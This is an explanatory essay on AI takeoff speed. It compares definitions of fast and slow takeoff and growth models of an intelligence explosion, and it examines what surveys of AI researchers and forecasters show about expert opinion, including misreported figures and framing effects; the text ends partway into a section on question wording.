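# Expert opinion on AI takeoff speed and its reliability as evidence for safety concern

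## What takeoff speed means and where expert opinion enters the argument

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. *Takeoff speed* can mean how long that period lasts or how much faster progress becomes during it, and writers do not always say which they mean. The topic has moved from speculation into policy because AI companies now use their own systems for much of the research and engineering that produces better ones, which is called AI R&D automation. Several prominent researchers think this could set off an *intelligence explosion*, a feedback loop in which automated research speeds up AI progress until years of it fit into months or less. Some also think that safety research, which aims mainly to reduce the risks of AI systems rather than make them more capable, is falling behind.

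Together these two opinions make a case for worry, and people who worry about AI often cite them. The case is hard to assess, partly because "fast takeoff" refers to several different forecasts.

### Four things that run together

*Timelines* are about when advanced AI arrives, which is a separate question from how fast takeoff is. Someone can expect human-level AI in 2060 and a takeoff of three weeks, or human-level AI next year and a takeoff of thirty years. The essay *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* combines a slow takeoff with the early arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

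How long takeoff lasts depends on how one defines its start and end. In a 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson measures it from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to when it could readily automate 100%. Others start at human-level AI, by which time most of Davidson's takeoff is over.

Progress can be very quick without jumping. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it would have taken to match a single advance, according to Matthew Barnett's catalogue *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (2020). Davidson expects about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs and AI that can do all of them, with clearly superhuman systems less than a year later. Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*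 (2023), compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely.

Another measure is acceleration, meaning how many times faster progress becomes. A tenfold speed-up that lasts six months produces five years of progress at the old pace, while one that lasts ten years produces a century's worth. A forecast of "ten times faster" is therefore incomplete unless it includes a duration.

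Using "slow takeoff" to mean "without jumps" has made the confusion worse. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* points out that a smooth takeoff may well be faster in calendar time, because moderately capable AI would already be helping to build better AI. One commenter on the post suggests dropping the adjectives and stating a start point, an end point and the time between them.

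### Three definitions and one invented case

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond humanity's combined intellectual ability. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He cared about the difference because governments could react to a slow takeoff, while a fast one would leave little time for anyone to organise a response.

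Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an economic test in 2018. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Even a slow takeoff would be much faster than usual growth, since doubling in four years takes about 19% a year and the world economy usually grows around 3%. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied the same four-to-one ratio to longer doubling times, using estimates of output since prehistory, and found only two likely cases of a fast takeoff. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC without ever having doubled in as few as 4,000 years before, and something similar probably happened around the beginning of farming, though the records are thin. The Industrial Revolution did not qualify. Barnett adds that someone may expect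 output never to double within a year, a position he calls "no takeoff".

The wording put to the most AI researchers comes from AI Impacts' surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It then presented the argument that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop could, in less than five years, make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster". The median respondent gave this argument an even chance of being broadly correct. This wording defines takeoff as a speed-up within a set time, and it covers technology in general, not just AI.

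These three definitions can classify the same events differently. Suppose that in January 2031 AI reaches roughly human level and takes over nearly all research and development. By January 2033 it far exceeds humanity's combined abilities, and by 2034 technology as a whole is advancing twelve times as fast as before. The need for factories, building permits and power lines slows economic growth, so world output doubles between 2032 and 2036 and again in 2037 alone.

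| Definition | What it measures | Verdict on the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Time from human-level AI to superintelligence | Moderate: two years |
| Christiano (2018) | Whether a four-year doubling of output precedes a one-year doubling | Slow: it does |
| AI Impacts survey | Whether technological progress speeds up more than tenfold in under five years | Fast: twelvefold in three years |

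If regulators instead kept the new technologies out of use until 2037, output would grow at 3% until then, and the whole backlog would arrive at once and double output within the year. The takeoff would now be fast by Christiano's test, even though the AI and the time available to make it safe were the same. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that if AI has little economic effect until it is nearly transformative, its development may be slow in technology and fast in GDP. A definition based on economic output therefore needs care when the question is safety, because output can stay flat while what people worry about is already happening in a data centre.

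### The feedback loop from Good onward

The reasoning behind a fast takeoff goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who published it in 1965. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed every person at all intellectual activities would also surpass them at designing machines. It could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in the essay *Technological Singularity*, Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to explain how to control it. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error doesn't affect his reasoning about takeoff.

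But even if each machine can build a better one, this reasoning doesn't establish how much better the next machine will be or how soon it will arrive. If each improvement is half the size of the previous one, the improvements never stop, but their total never reaches twice the first. Most later work on the subject is an attempt to find out whether the improvements shrink.

Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil around the turn of the century, wrote differential equations for the feedback loop. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson then argued at length about whether a single AI could improve itself past the rest of the world, a scenario Yudkowsky's side called "foom". Hanson objected to the idea that one project would leave everyone else behind. Readers often class him as "slow", but, as Barnett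 notes, he argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months.

Bostrom modelled the growth rate of intelligence as the effort applied to improving it divided by how hard it is to improve. He expected effort to climb steeply after a *crossover* point, past which the AI's own work drives most of its improvement, and thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely. Grace was unconvinced, and her reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 6* (2014), sets out the argument in ten steps and identifies the most controversial as the claim that human-level AI would either grow explosively or already be close to crossover. She uses Google as an example. If its search engine gets 10% faster, and its staff spend about 0.5% of their working time searching, the company saves 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is negligible,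 and it could become explosive only if the product did most of the work of making itself.

AI companies are trying to arrange that. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe the loop: AI systems that get better at research enlarge the effective research workforce, which then produces better systems that enlarge it again. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They estimate that once AI reaches expert level at research, one leading developer's present computing power could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. This assumes that such AI costs about as much to run as today's systems.

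They concentrate on software because an improved program can be put back to work almost at once, while better chips take years to design and manufacture. Chips can also create feedback loops, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production. *When AI Builds AI* (2026), from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that some observers see the early stages of Good's explosion in present practice, while others see a tool comparable to modern programming languages or the spreadsheet. Anthropic put the share of its R&D work that AI completes with only high-level supervision at 26% in August 2026, and such figures can be read as support for either view.

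### A minimal growth model

Whether the steps shrink is a question about two quantities. Let A stand for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues borrow a standard formula from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the rate at which software improves. λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress comes from extra researchers working at the same time, and it is below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the software gets better.

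After full automation, the researchers are copies of the AI. Software that runs twice as efficiently allows twice as many copies on the same chips, so E rises in proportion to A. Under the formula, the percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β and slows down if λ is smaller.

Economists write r for the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times software quality doubles with each sustained doubling of research effort. When r is above 1, doubling the effort more than doubles software quality, which more than doubles the number of AI researchers, and each round takes less time than the last. When r is below 1, each round takes longer and the acceleration fades. When r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate.

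Small differences in r matter a great deal. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. They average Ho and Whitfill's estimates across three fields of AI research to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The table shows nine doublings, a 512-fold improvement, for those figures and for two lower values of r with β set to 1.

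| r | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.5 months | 18 months | about 7.5 years |
| 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | about 3.4 years |
| 1.39 | 4.5 months | about 16 days | about 17 months |

The bottom row shows Chan and colleagues' headline result, that progress is ten times as fast as today after roughly a year and a half. Further along the same row, the model reaches infinite quality at about 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen. Such models can fit part of a trajectory well, but they must fail before the end of it.

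The bottom row of the table is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill's 90% intervals for r in three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so the top row falls within two of the three. The average λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, whereas growth economists normally hold λ to 1 or less. Holding it to 1 and keeping r the same lengthens the tenfold speed-up only from about 17 months to about 23. A more serious worry, which Chan and colleagues raise themselves, is that the data come from years when computing power was growing fast. Some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to the extra chips, in which case r would be lower once the supply of chips grows more slowly. However, most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise r.

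The formula also omits the computing power that research needs for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the prospect of an explosion depends heavily on whether labour can replace that computing power. If a larger workforce can make do with fewer experiments per researcher, an explosion looks possible. If labour and experiments are poor substitutes, a fixed stock of chips limits useful research effort however many AI researchers there are. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a constant number of human researchers could set one off unaided, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

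Time is another limit. Ord shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time per cycle of the loop shrinks towards zero, and large training runs can now take three months or more. Some research tasks may also be hard to automate and delay the rest.

A fast takeoff in the survey's sense could happen even if r did not stay above 1. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes self-sustaining acceleration, where the growth rate keeps climbing, from a temporary rise. Replacing thousands of researchers with millions could produce a large temporary rise even if returns then diminished. If this rise spread to technology as a whole and made progress more than ten times faster within five years, AI Impacts' argument would be correct even though the acceleration had not sustained itself.

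### The argument from expert opinion

On several of these points there is little to measure. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They have no empirical data on which research tasks will resist automation, and no direct evidence on how far slow processes such as training runs would limit the pace. Someone who wants a probability of a fast takeoff has to fill the gaps with judgement, and the obvious people to ask are those who build AI. The argument that follows from their answers runs like this:

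1. Experts on AI think a fast takeoff plausible.
2. Their opinion is good evidence that it is plausible.
3. Safety research lags behind AI capabilities.
4. A fast takeoff would leave less time for safety research to catch up.
5. Therefore concern is warranted.

The argument can fail at any premise. Experts may not hold the opinion that people attribute to them, or may hold it under one description and not another. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) gave the 25 researchers they interviewed a definition of an intelligence explosion that includes "exponential growth in AI capabilities". In the growth model, growth is exponential when r equals 1, and the growth rate does not increase. A researcher could therefore accept an explosion in that sense and reject the tenfold speed-up in the AI Impacts survey without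 contradiction.

Even experts who hold the opinion may be poor judges of takeoff speed. Knowing how to train a neural network is different from knowing how research productivity will change under conditions nobody has seen. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* raises this objection to Bostrom's use of surveys, and Grace and colleagues concede much of it, writing that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. Citing both expert opinion and growth models may also count the same evidence twice. If researchers expect a fast takeoff because they have read the growth models, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the models themselves.

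The claim that safety research lags means that AI of a given capability will arrive before the safety methods it needs are available. Counting papers or comparing budgets cannot establish this, because whether a field keeps up also depends on how hard its problems are. Experts often supply this premise as well as the one about takeoff speed, so doubts about their judgement can apply to both.

A fast takeoff leaves less calendar time for safety research, but automated researchers could speed up that research too. Suppose the outstanding safety problems need ten years of work at today's pace, and takeoff lasts one year. If safety research runs ten times faster during that year, the work gets done. If it runs only three times faster, seven years of work remain. The premise that a fast takeoff leaves less time for safety therefore depends on capabilities speeding up more than safety research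 does. Ord thinks this is likely because automation would speed up AI development relative to safety research, deliberation inside companies and society's ability to respond. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could accelerate safety research, but they expect many protective measures to depend on slower work in the physical world. For example, a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient.

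Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion also assumes that powerful AI without adequate safety methods would be dangerous and that some response would help. It leaves open which response to choose, and more burdensome responses should require stronger evidence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses the same condition that r exceed 1 and finds the evidence on it inconclusive, but still says developers should be prepared for explosive growth. A plausible risk can justify preparation, attention and more research, but regulation needs a stronger case, and a pause in AI development needs a stronger one still.

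The conclusion also does not depend entirely on takeoff being fast. AI that improved over decades could still cause serious harm if nobody learned to control it, and *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds that a slow takeoff is more likely to end well but is not unambiguously safer. Someone who considers every expert forecast of an intelligence explosion worthless may still have grounds for concern, but would have to argue for them directly.

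## What surveys of AI researchers found about fast takeoff

The largest body of evidence on AI researchers' views on takeoff comes from AI Impacts, which surveyed them in 2016, 2022 and 2023 and asked the same three takeoff questions each time. In 2016 and 2022 it wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. In 2023 it added four venues and received 2,778 replies.

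People often quote that total alongside the results on takeoff, but far fewer respondents answered those questions. AI Impacts gave each person a random part of the questionnaire, and its three takeoff questions received 299, 298 and 282 answers in 2023.

The publication date can also be misleading. The paper by Grace and colleagues appeared in a journal in October 2025, but the researchers surveyed had answered in October 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) had already released the results as a preprint. At the time of the survey, respondents were still forecasting when AI would be able to fine-tune a language model without human help, and they gave it at least an even chance by 2028.

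### The questions and the answers

One of the three questions presents the explosion argument, that automated research could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. Respondents chose one of five probability ranges for how likely the argument was "to be broadly correct". The 2023 figures below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and the earlier figures come from its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

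| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |

The median answer falls in the middle band, "about even", in all three surveys. If we treat each answer as the midpoint of its band, the average probability is about 44% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023. But only about a quarter of respondents chose the middle band, and the rest leaned one way or the other. In 2023, almost as many respondents rated the argument "quite unlikely" as "about even".

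For the other two questions, AI Impacts told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, and asked what would follow within two years and within thirty. One concerned the chance that machine intelligence would make technology worldwide improve dramatically faster, "e.g. by a factor of ten". The other concerned the chance of AI "vastly better than humans at all professions". The medians in 2023 were:

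| Outcome | Within 2 years of HLMI | Within 30 years of HLMI |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than people at all professions | 10% | 60% |

Both outcomes are defined loosely. Tenfold is only an example, so a respondent could count a fivefold increase as dramatic. AI Impacts also explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so AI no more able than the first HLMI would qualify if it ran at a thousandth of the price. Stricter wording would presumably have produced lower numbers.

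Subtracting the medians gives a rough picture of the typical respondent, who saw about a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI, a 60% chance of one between two and thirty years after, and a 20% chance that it would come later or never. For vastly superior AI, the split was 10%, 50% and 40%. So most of these researchers expected machines to transform the pace of technology eventually, but few expected this within two years of HLMI.

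Individual answers varied widely. In 2016, at least a quarter of respondents put the chance of vastly superior AI within two years at 1% or less, and at least another quarter put it at 25% or more.

The medians have hardly moved. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* has the same figures, except that the median for vastly superior AI within thirty years was 50%. The forecast date for an even chance of HLMI, however, moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 one. ChatGPT came out between the two, and it seems to have changed researchers' minds about when advanced AI would arrive but not about what would happen next. This is reasonable, since a better chatbot is little evidence of whether research gets harder as software improves. But people also give round numbers like 10%, 20% and 80% when they have no detailed model of the question, and such answers would be stable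 whatever happened in AI.

### The 53% figure

Adding the top three rows for 2023 gives 53%, which some reports have misreported as the share of AI researchers who think an intelligence explosion is at least 50% likely. The survey doesn't show that, because the middle band begins at 41%. In its summary of the 2022 survey, AI Impacts correctly described the equivalent figure, 54%, as the share of respondents who gave a probability above 40%.

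A chart in the journal paper's appendix makes the mistake easier to make. Its caption groups the top three answers and reports that a majority has chosen one of them since 2016. The chart also lists the percentage ranges in reverse order, so "quite likely" appears next to 0–20%. The caption describes a speed-up within five years of HLMI, although the explosion question does not mention HLMI.

Between 29% and 53% of respondents in 2023 thought the argument was at least 50% likely. The lower figure counts only those who chose a band above 60%. The upper figure adds everyone in the middle band, which ran from 41% to 60%, and is right only if none of them had a number below 50% in mind. If their estimates were spread evenly across the band, the total would be about 42%.

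That is possible, since the band was labelled "about even chance" and many who chose it may have meant fifty-fifty. But if so, their answers support the opposite view equally well. About 71% of respondents chose "about even" or lower, so one could report just as accurately that 71% of AI researchers think the argument is no more than 50% likely to be correct. Of all respondents, 29% were clearly in favour and 47% clearly against.

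The median is also uncertain. With 299 answers, the margin of error from chance in who received the question is nearly six percentage points either way. In the sample, 47% chose the bottom two bands, but the share among all the researchers who might have replied could be slightly over half, in which case the median would be "unlikely".

Another problem with treating this result as a forecast is that respondents were judging a conditional argument. It says that if AI does nearly all research and development, the resulting feedback loop *could* speed up technological progress more than tenfold. A researcher might accept all of this and still think that AI will not reach that point for a century, or that governments would step in first. Another might expect AI research to go ten times faster while drug trials and bridge-building carry on much as before. Most people would call that an intelligence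 explosion, but this researcher ought to reject the argument as worded, because it concerns technological progress in general.

Grace and colleagues considered all three questions together and concluded that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave the possibility substantial credence. This seems right, and it is enough to support the claim that experts think a fast takeoff is plausible, but not the stronger claim that they expect one.

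### Whether the three answers conflict

An even chance of a tenfold speed-up in under five years seems high next to a 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI, though the figures do not strictly contradict one another. People can make experts sound worried by quoting the first figure, or relaxed by quoting the second or the 10% chance of vastly superior AI.

The simplest reason is that the questions covered different lengths of time. One person could, without contradiction, give a dramatic speed-up a 20% chance within two years, 45% within five and 80% within thirty. AI Impacts did not ask about five years after HLMI, so nobody knows what its respondents would have said.

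The starting points also differ. AI Impacts told respondents to judge HLMI by "feasibility, not adoption", so HLMI exists once machines *could* do every task better and more cheaply than people. The explosion argument starts when AI *does* nearly all research and development. Years might pass between the two while companies build data centres and reorganise laboratories around the new systems, so the feedback loop might barely have begun two years after HLMI.

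Technological progress could also accelerate before HLMI. HLMI has to master every task, including surgery and wiring a house, but AI might take over most research well before it can do either. Technology could then already be advancing ten times faster when HLMI arrives. Someone who expected this would firmly believe in a fast takeoff, yet could give a low probability to another dramatic increase in the two years after HLMI. The 20% may therefore reflect the views of some people who expect the explosion to come early, as well as people who doubt it will come at all.

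Respondents gave higher probabilities to faster technological progress than to vastly superior AI, both within two years and within thirty. This makes sense if very many machines at roughly human level would be enough to speed up progress.

Finally, in 2023 each takeoff question went to a different group of respondents, so the three medians need not form a coherent view. Probably few respondents had a settled picture of the sequence anyway. In 2016, the median answer for when machines would have an even chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job was 50 years, while the group asked about HLMI gave 40 years for all tasks, including that job. The wording of the questions probably explains much of this gap, but it still matters because automating AI research is supposed to start the intelligence explosion.

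### An earlier survey with different definitions

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, had asked four groups a similar question in 2012 and 2013. They invited about 550 people and received 170 replies. AI was a very different field then. When asked which approaches would contribute most to human-level machines, 48% of respondents ticked cognitive science and 40% artificial neural networks, the technology behind today's leading systems.

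Respondents had to assume that HLMI exists and estimate the chance that AI which "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" would follow within two years and within thirty. The median estimates were 10% for two years and 75% for thirty. The means were 19% and 62%, because a minority gave high probabilities for two years and another minority gave low ones for thirty.

| Group | Replies | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
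|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 | 10% | 75% |

The overall 75% is higher than the medians of three of the four groups, largely because attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence sent more than 40% of the replies. Müller and Bostrom describe these attendees as committed to general AI as a research goal. The most-cited authors probably resemble AI Impacts' respondents most closely, and their 5% and 50% are near the 10% and 50% that AI Impacts found in 2016.

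The resemblance is only approximate, because Müller and Bostrom used an easier definition of "HLMI". They defined it as AI that can do *most* human professions at least as well as a *typical* human, while AI Impacts required it to do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. The end of the interval was also easier to reach, since AI had to surpass people in most professions instead of all of them. Because both ends were easier to reach, we can't tell whether the interval is longer or shorter than the one AI Impacts asked about.

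Müller and Bostrom described the two-year answers as "a low probability for a fast takeoff". In *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom was writing at the time, a takeoff of a year or two counts as moderate, not fast. The 10% therefore covers both fast and moderate takeoffs as the book defines them, and the survey has no separate figure for a takeoff that is over within a week.

### Experts and superforecasters on a threefold acceleration

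A more recent survey had far fewer participants and a much more exact question. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran it as a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, around the time OpenAI released GPT-5. The participants were 8 experts in forecasting AI and 10 superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts but are usually not specialists in the subject. Five of the experts had an advanced degree in a relevant field or research experience in machine learning.

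METR measured progress by effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. If a developer trains a new model with twice the computing power of the old one, and better algorithms halve the computing power needed for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that, during some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had over the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be at least three times the earlier pace. Deciding when two very different models perform equally well is difficult, and METR left this to an imagined panel of experts who would compare the models' economic value.

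The definition specifies both a rate and a duration, so it is less vague than "fast takeoff". It also describes a much milder event than the AI Impacts surveys do, since it requires the pace of AI progress to triple, whereas their explosion argument has technology as a whole advancing more than ten times faster. But the two years must fit in before 2029, so they have to begin by about the end of 2026, and someone certain of an explosive takeoff in 2035 should have answered close to zero. The answers therefore depend on timelines as well as takeoff speed, a problem the AI Impacts questions avoid by assuming that advanced AI already exists.

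The median expert gave the threefold acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought it unlikely that the growth of physical computing power would speed up much. They thought acceleration was most likely to come from improvements made after a model's initial training.

METR then asked how these estimates would change if AI reached certain milestones. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month, the medians became 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. METR concluded that this result would settle most of the disagreement between the groups. But nearly all the movement came from the superforecasters, and the experts' median rose by only half a point. Perhaps the experts already expected AI to manage such projects. With eight people, a median can also stay the same while individuals change their minds in opposite directions.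 Both medians were still only about one in five, so even if AI beat researchers at month-long projects, both groups would think a threefold acceleration before 2029 improbable.

Both groups said they would learn little from AI beating people at RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks that take about a day, because many of them already expected this to happen by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert participants would think a threefold acceleration more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

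The superforecasters and experts disagreed most about what would happen to society. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. For each event, the superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% and the experts' was above 18%. Both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions when they supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the superforecasters had started so low that their estimates changed little in absolute terms.

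In their written explanations, experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, and expected it to cause enormous changes in energy use. Superforecasters were divided on whether it meant that, and thought technical obstacles, physical limits and human intervention would keep the consequences in check. People can therefore agree on how fast AI will improve and disagree almost completely about whether the outcome will be dangerous, so agreement on takeoff speed might do little to settle the argument over safety.

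These results come from 18 people, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR calls them only suggestive and some of the summary figures fragile. With a different eight experts, the median could easily have been 10% or 40%.

### Newer forecasts and the missing question

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the panel has over 330 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters. It would be a good group to ask about takeoff, but its published forecasts address the subject only indirectly.

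The Forecasting Research Institute's survey wave of November and December 2025 is the closest in subject to fast takeoff. The institute designed it around the idea that AI-driven research could lead to an explosion of capabilities, and *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts of things that such an explosion might affect. The median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to rise from 14% in 2026 to 33% by the end of 2030, a level that GPT-5.2 reached soon after the survey closed. The median expert forecasts also had leading AI companies' value per employee rising by about 40% by 2030, to $20 million, and the world's capacity in very large data centres reaching 2.6 times its 2024 level.

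These forecasts suggest that the panel doesn't expect AI research to take off before 2030. But they don't cover what the panel would expect once AI had automated research, so a person could give exactly these answers and still predict an intelligence explosion in 2045.

Another wave, from April and May 2026, was about timelines. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median year if that happens. The institute defines AGI as AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all useful non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is less demanding than HLMI, which must also do physical work and cost less than people, so a takeoff measured from this AGI could start years earlier.

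Two forecasts from the same wave suggest that progress will slow in the late 2020s, the opposite of what a feedback loop in AI research would produce. Both concern METR's time horizon, which here means the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and gave an even chance of 8 hours by 2030. Each step slightly more than doubles the time horizon, but the first takes about eight months and the second three to four years. The superforecasters' medians, 3.5 hours by the end of the year and 8 hours by 2028, imply a milder slowdown. However, the typical answers to two separate questions may not be what any one person believes. METR also measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview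 before the survey closed, so most of the first step had already happened by then.

On average, the panel's experts put an 11% chance on AI mattering as much by 2040 as the rise of humans did, the top level of the institute's scale. An intelligence explosion that had run its course by then would surely belong at that level, so the average expert can't have thought one much more likely than that. Like METR's threefold acceleration, this forecast has a deadline, so it can't be compared with AI Impacts' 10% and 20%, which cover periods that begin only when HLMI exists.

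The next two waves covered AI's major risks and its benefits, the latter in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. The October 2023 answers therefore seem to be the most recent estimates of takeoff speed from a large sample of AI researchers. At that time, AI doing most of the work of AI research was hypothetical. AI companies have since automated part of that work, and nobody seems to have asked a comparable sample whether this has changed their views.

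## How question wording and choice of respondents change the answers

A *framing effect* occurs when changing a question's wording, but not its substance, changes how people answer. Results also depend on the *selection of the sample*, meaning whom the survey invites, because people who publish conference papers may think differently from company executives or safety campaigners. *Response bias* occurs when the opinions of those invited affect whether they reply.

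AI Impacts' figures on takeoff, such as the 20% chance of a dramatic speed-up within two years of HLMI, come from asking one kind of respondent questions worded in one way. How far to trust these figures depends partly on how much other survey answers about AI have varied with the wording or the respondents.

### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts has tested wording most thoroughly on timelines. In 2023 it asked one group of respondents when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every *task*, would be feasible, and another when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. A job consists largely of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly. Yet the forecast date for a 50% chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of about 70 years. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016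 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues do not know why, but the two questions differed in more than one word. Only the people asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first gave forecasts for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They then named a job that they expected to be among the last to be automated, most commonly one in computing or mathematics, close to their own work. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date. Some of the gap could therefore reflect a real difference in what people had in mind, but it is hard to see why machines that could do every task would need another 70 years before they could do every job.

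A second test changed only the question format. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the probability that HLMI would be feasible by certain fixed years. The first group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. A person with a settled view would give consistent answers in both formats.

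AI Impacts also tried an indirect method. It asked researchers how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level ability since they started working in it, and projected the same pace forward. The method is crude because areas of AI differ and most respondents said progress had sped up.

| Method, 2023 survey | Years until human-level AI |
|---|---|
| All tasks, fixed probabilities | 17 |
| Projection from progress in the respondent's own area | 19 |
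| All tasks, both formats combined | 24 |
| All tasks, fixed years | 34 |
| All occupations, both formats combined | 93 |

The widely quoted date of 2047 is the combined figure, so it depends on AI Impacts having split its respondents equally between the formats. The date would have been about 2040 with fixed probabilities alone and about 2057 with fixed years alone. That difference is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The shift still seems real, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years, and even the later 2023 date was earlier than the combined 2022 forecast.

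The takeoff questions came in only one format. The questions about two and thirty years after HLMI resemble the fixed-year format, which produced the later dates. If that format has the same effect here, asking how many years after HLMI a dramatic speed-up would come might have led the same researchers to predict a faster takeoff.

### Percentages and odds

The largest framing effect on record in this field was among members of the public, not experts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters estimated the risk of various catastrophes, and it put some of the same questions to the public. These public respondents were college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, according to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute.

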